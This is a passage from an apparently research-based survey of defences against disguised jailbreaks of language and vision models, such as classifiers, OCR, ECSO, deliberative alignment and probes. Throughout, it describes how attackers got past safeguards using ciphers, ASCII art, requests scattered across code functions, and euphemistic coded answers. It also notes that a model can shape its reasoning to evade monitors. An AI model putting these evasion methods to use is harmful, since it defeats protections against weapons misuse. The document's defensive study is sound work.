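Keyword lists and perplexity filters do little against these attacks. ArtPrompt's asterisk drawings and CAMO's simple sums both got past perplexity filters because neither looked improbable enough to be flagged.

Decoding the text first works much better when a standard decoder exists. Attackers can apply several codes in turn, but computers can undo many of these combinations. With 21 known codes, there are 441 ways to decode a string twice and 9,261 ways to decode it three times. Simple decoders are fast enough to try hundreds of combinations on a suspicious string. They don't help with an invented cipher unless the software also finds the key.

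Anthropic trained its input classifier to recognise disguises instead of undoing each one. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a model write example conversations about each. They then varied the examples by translating and rewording them and applying known jailbreaks. They also trained the classifier to block messages that try to set up a private code, much as Rivasseau later proposed.

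Detection improved with more training data, more kinds of variation and a larger classifier. Larger input classifiers also performed better on attacks unlike those in their training data. These results offer some support for Wei and colleagues' call for safeguards as capable as the model, although Anthropic has also used classifiers smaller than the model they protect.

On a sample of prompts from human testers, adding the input classifier lowered the attack success rate from about 14% to 2%. Cunningham and colleagues describe later attacks that often got past the classifier by scattering a question through an otherwise harmless computer program, so that each of several functions returns a few words of the question. These attacks tended to become detectable only after the model had started to answer, because the reassembled text resembled ciphers that the classifier had learned to block.

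### Text inside a picture

OCR lets a text filter check screenshots, including most of FigStep's images. ASCII art saved as an image is harder to check because its small text forms larger letters. If someone draws "lemon" in large letters made of the words "love" and "peace", ordinary OCR software would probably return "love" and "peace" and miss "lemon", which a person could see by stepping back from the screen.

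Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes*, drew 20 offensive English words or phrases and 20 Chinese ones, each with eight kinds of character, from solid blocks to fragments of cheerful poems. They saved every drawing at ten sizes, starting at a tenth of full size, for a total of 3,200 images. Eight vision-language models classified the emotion in each image as positive, negative or neutral. Hua and West counted "negative" as a detection, reasoning that the small characters were harmless and only the large word could prompt that label.

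The first column of figures below averages over all models, all sizes and both languages. The other two columns give results for full-size English words on the two best detectors.

| Letters drawn with | All models and sizes | Gemini 3 Flash, full size | Kimi K2.5, full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 45% | 60% | 55% |
| Emoji | 41% | 40% | 60% |
| Symbols | 14–27% | 30% | 45% |
| Digits | 14–27% | 0% | 10% |
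| Capital letters | 14–27% | 0% | 0% |
| Chinese words | 21% | – | – |
| Poem fragments | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| English words | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Drawings made of readable text were the hardest to detect. The models seem to have read the small words and missed the large word they formed, even though they could often recognize a word drawn in blocks.

Shrinking the image significantly improved detection in 37 of the 62 combinations of model and character type that the researchers could test, and significantly worsened it in none. At small sizes the characters blur together and leave only the outline of the large word. Two models from Chinese companies detected 69% of the words drawn in Chinese text at a tenth of full size, but none at 80% of full size or above. The best size varied between models, and Mistral Small detected almost nothing at any size.

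The detection rates are probably too low, because a model could read the word and still fail the test. In one published example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly read a disguised swear word drawn in blocks, but labelled the image neutral because it saw only plain text in a basic font. Hua and West treat such cases as rare exceptions. But the test uses only 20 words per language, so a few mild or oddly spelled ones could lower every score. This affects the comparison between sizes less, because the words were the same at every size.

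Hua and West recommend that moderators shrink images before checking them, but did not test this defence. Checking only a shrunken copy would not be enough, because shrinking also destroys ordinary small print. An operator would need to check several sizes, including the exact version that the model receives, because the calendar attack hid its instructions there.

### Turning the picture into words

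A description can cover images that contain no text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence of this kind called ECSO, which needs no extra training. The model first drafts an answer as usual and is then prompted to check whether the draft is harmful. If it isn't, the user receives the draft. If it is, the model writes a description of the image tailored to the user's question, then answers again using the description instead of the image.

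For example, a user might send a picture of the printed word "lemon" and ask "How do I bake a cake with this?" The model drafts a recipe and, when asked, identifies it as breaking the rule about lemons. It then describes the image as showing the word "lemon". Together, the question and the description contain the whole request as text, a form the model has learned to refuse.

The researchers tested ECSO on the eight MM-SafetyBench topics that language models usually handle safely. These are the shares of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B:

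| Form of the request | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question, no image | 81.9% | – |
| Generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Printed phrase | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Picture and printed phrase | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The paper lists starting averages of 31.7% and 32.1% for the last two rows, but its results for the eight topics average 48.1% and 48.8%, which are consistent with the improvements it reports.

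With ECSO, the model answered image requests more safely than it had answered plain typed ones. The researchers attribute this to the final step, which also instructs the model to answer harmlessly and ethically, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the description. A separate test on harmful typed questions with harmless pictures gives a better idea. When the model received the description and the instruction but also kept the image, 85.6% of its answers were harmless, compared with 91.8% when the software removed the image.

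Across five models and three sets of ordinary questions, the models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their drafts. A false alarm does less damage than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer based on the description. The method adds delay, because every question needs a complete draft and a second call to the model before the user sees anything, and a flagged question needs two more calls.

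Gou and colleagues acknowledge that ECSO depends on the language model's own safety training. ECSO turns an image attack into a text attack, which helps only if the model resists the text version. Azulay and colleagues' paired tests give a rough idea of when it would. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the cipher worked far less often as text than as an image, so converting it to text should help. On Gemini 3 Flash, the text version worked nearly as well as the image. Picture riddles worked less well than typed ones on every model, so an operator who described every riddle in words might make the attack more effective. ECSO would partly avoid this problem because it describes an image only after the model has drafted something harmful.

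### Reading text and image together

A single classifier can also receive the typed text and the image together. OpenAI protects its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, this way. A safety model trained to reason about a user's intent checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and blocks the request if any of them violates policy. It then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. None of the filters tested against CAMO worked this way.

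An image can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request, but some evidence suggests that it does not make the model worse at judging whether an answer is safe. Gou and colleagues asked five models to label 1,000 of LLaVA-1.5's answers as safe or unsafe. The models were about as accurate with the image as without it, and two of them got more than 95% right. However, the models were judging finished answers, which is easier than working out what a puzzle asks for.

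A joint classifier receives all the clues to a CAMO puzzle but still has to solve it. Huang and colleagues' guard models had the key to every invented cipher, yet none separated attacks from harmless requests well. A classifier trained on split requests and requests shown as images might do better.

Company reports from 2026 include some results on such requests, but the results are hard to relate to particular attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of forbidden requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally answered them more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. The test description does not distinguish openly harmful pictures from hidden words. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI reported a separate refusal rate for screenshots of forbidden text.

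### The model's own reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can decode a request and then judge the decoded version. OpenAI trained its o-series models to do this with deliberative alignment. This method starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety material. The developers show the model the relevant safety rules alongside each request and collect examples in which its reasoning refers to them. They then remove the rules from the examples and train the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the rules. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a scoring model with access to the rules rewards better answers.

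In OpenAI's ROT13 example, the user also told o1 not to print the decoded message. This instruction had helped earlier attacks, but it did not help here because o1 decoded the message letter by letter in its reasoning before refusing.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks from StrongREJECT better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and wrongly refused fewer harmless questions. That test mixes many kinds of jailbreak, so it doesn't measure how often o1 refuses encoded requests. The best evidence on ciphers comes from other groups and is mixed. Reasoning stopped Rivasseau's letter substitutions but not all of MetaCipher's ciphers.

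Later models seem to resist fixed disguises better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and found that they resisted fixed obfuscation almost completely, and that most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, with its other safeguards switched off. Half of those attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training.

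A separate monitor can also find the decoded request, in plain English, in the model's reasoning. This works only as long as the reasoning is a reliable record. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI was testing for the model's own misbehaviour, not users' ciphers, and it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning.

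### Checking the answer

A user who hides a harmful word in a prompt still needs an answer they can read. An output classifier can check that answer without decoding the prompt, because the target model has already decoded it. If the answer is text, the classifier doesn't need to read images either.

Azulay and colleagues ran a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on answers to their visual cipher. The classifier has 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the smaller Qwen model they had attacked. A model that small would have had little chance of decoding the pictures, but they report that it flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals.

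The test was easier because the visual cipher requires the model to write out the decoded request before answering it, so the classifier also received the request in plain English. The rate of flagged refusals is also weak evidence of how often the classifier would block ordinary, harmless answers in practice, which an operator needs to know.

Anthropic has published much more extensive tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by an input and an output classifier, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To earn the full amount, a participant had to find one method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total. Their methods included encodings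 and text in images.

None of the 113 reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The more successful ones mostly reworded questions to sound innocent or produced very long answers that happened to satisfy the automated grader. The paper gives no separate results for encodings or images, but neither was among the main successful methods.

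This version was far too strict, because it would have refused about 44% of real conversations with Claude. The researchers then built a second version from a smaller model and tested it on computer-generated attacks concerning chemical weapons. The attacks included ciphers and translations, and the main test used only attacks unlike those in the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to fewer than 5%. They raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. They blocked harmless questions about chemistry more often.

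Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system needs much less computation. A linear probe, which reuses numbers the model computes anyway, checks every conversation. It passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. A final score combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. The researchers estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

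The comparison covered four designs, and human testers tried to break each one. A jailbreak counted as "serious" if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
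| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in cost is clear, but the ranking by safety is less certain because serious jailbreaks were rare. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, because testers found eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This comparison is still rough because the forbidden questions and the rewards changed between tests.

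Cunningham and colleagues also compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that improvement did not come from the change of design, because the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the reward programme found such methods against the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

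All these results concern weapons capable of mass harm. Companies guard against misuse in other subjects much less heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. When a prompt hides a word from a less protected subject, there may be no output classifier of this quality to check the response.

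Stricter classifiers also still inconvenience legitimate users. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and expects its classifiers to block some harmless requests. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In the card's tests, the underlying model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, so the classifiers may be making up for weaker refusals on the subjects they cover.

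### When the answer is in code

An output classifier loses its advantage if the user asks for a disguised answer. For example, attackers got past Anthropic's older system by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings" or describe a procedure in metaphors. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a classifier can read many codes, including Base64, without seeing the user's question, but not a private substitution such as "sunshine" for lemon. A more capable output classifier would not solve this problem.

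An exchange classifier receives the key along with the answer, but it may not be able to use it, as Zhu and colleagues' most elaborate ciphers showed. It also has to receive every part of the conversation. If the key is in a picture, a classifier that reads only typed text misses it, just as one that reads only the answer would.

Operators could also translate coded answers into plain English before checking them, as Sharma and colleagues did with a language model when they graded attacks. Doing this for every suspicious conversation would add cost and make it harder to stop an answer partway through, and a classifier can't protect against an answer the user has already read. During Sharma and colleagues' contest, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers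 found the error.

Answers in code are often worse, but the penalty is smaller for more capable models, so operators can't rely on it as a safeguard.

### Does text safety training carry over to images?

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that safety training on text largely protects models against harmful images too. If so, developers could fix most of these weaknesses without collecting harmful pictures. They used textual unlearning, which trains a model on text alone to stop producing harmful answers. This lowered attack success rates to below 8% for both text attacks and attacks that combined text with images. Adding images to the training data brought no further benefit and needed up to six times as much computation. They reasoned that a vision-language model eventually brings all its inputs together in the language model, so a change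 there should apply to images as well.

Gou and colleagues' results from the same year support part of this view. They gave five open models harmful typed questions with harmless pictures that the questions did not depend on. Only about 20% of the answers from four of the models were harmless, whereas nearly all answers from all five were harmless when the pictures were removed. The researchers conclude that the language models had kept their safety training but that an image suppressed it.

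Later experiments are less favourable to training on text alone. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* found that training on images protected models better than training on a mixture of images and text. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the typed cipher far more reliably than the same cipher in pictures. Zhang and colleagues' blank images made some newer models refuse more often and others less, so the suppression that Gou and colleagues found no longer looks general.

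Some of the disagreement may come from what the training changes. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a request written as a row of symbols is a very different input. Unlearning makes the harmful answer less likely, and the answer is text in either case. If this explanation is right, textual unlearning should protect a model from picture ciphers for much the same reason that an output classifier can catch them, and it should be weaker when the user asks for an encoded answer.

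The same model's text training can also carry over well to one attack, such as a screenshot of text, and poorly to another, such as a picture puzzle. The model may recognise a phrase printed in an image as a request it learned to refuse in text, but fail to recognise the same request when it has to assemble it from symbols or a scene. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, refused harmful text almost equally often whether it was typed or printed in an image, but refused harmful pictures without text somewhat less often. A developer who tested only screenshots would miss this gap.
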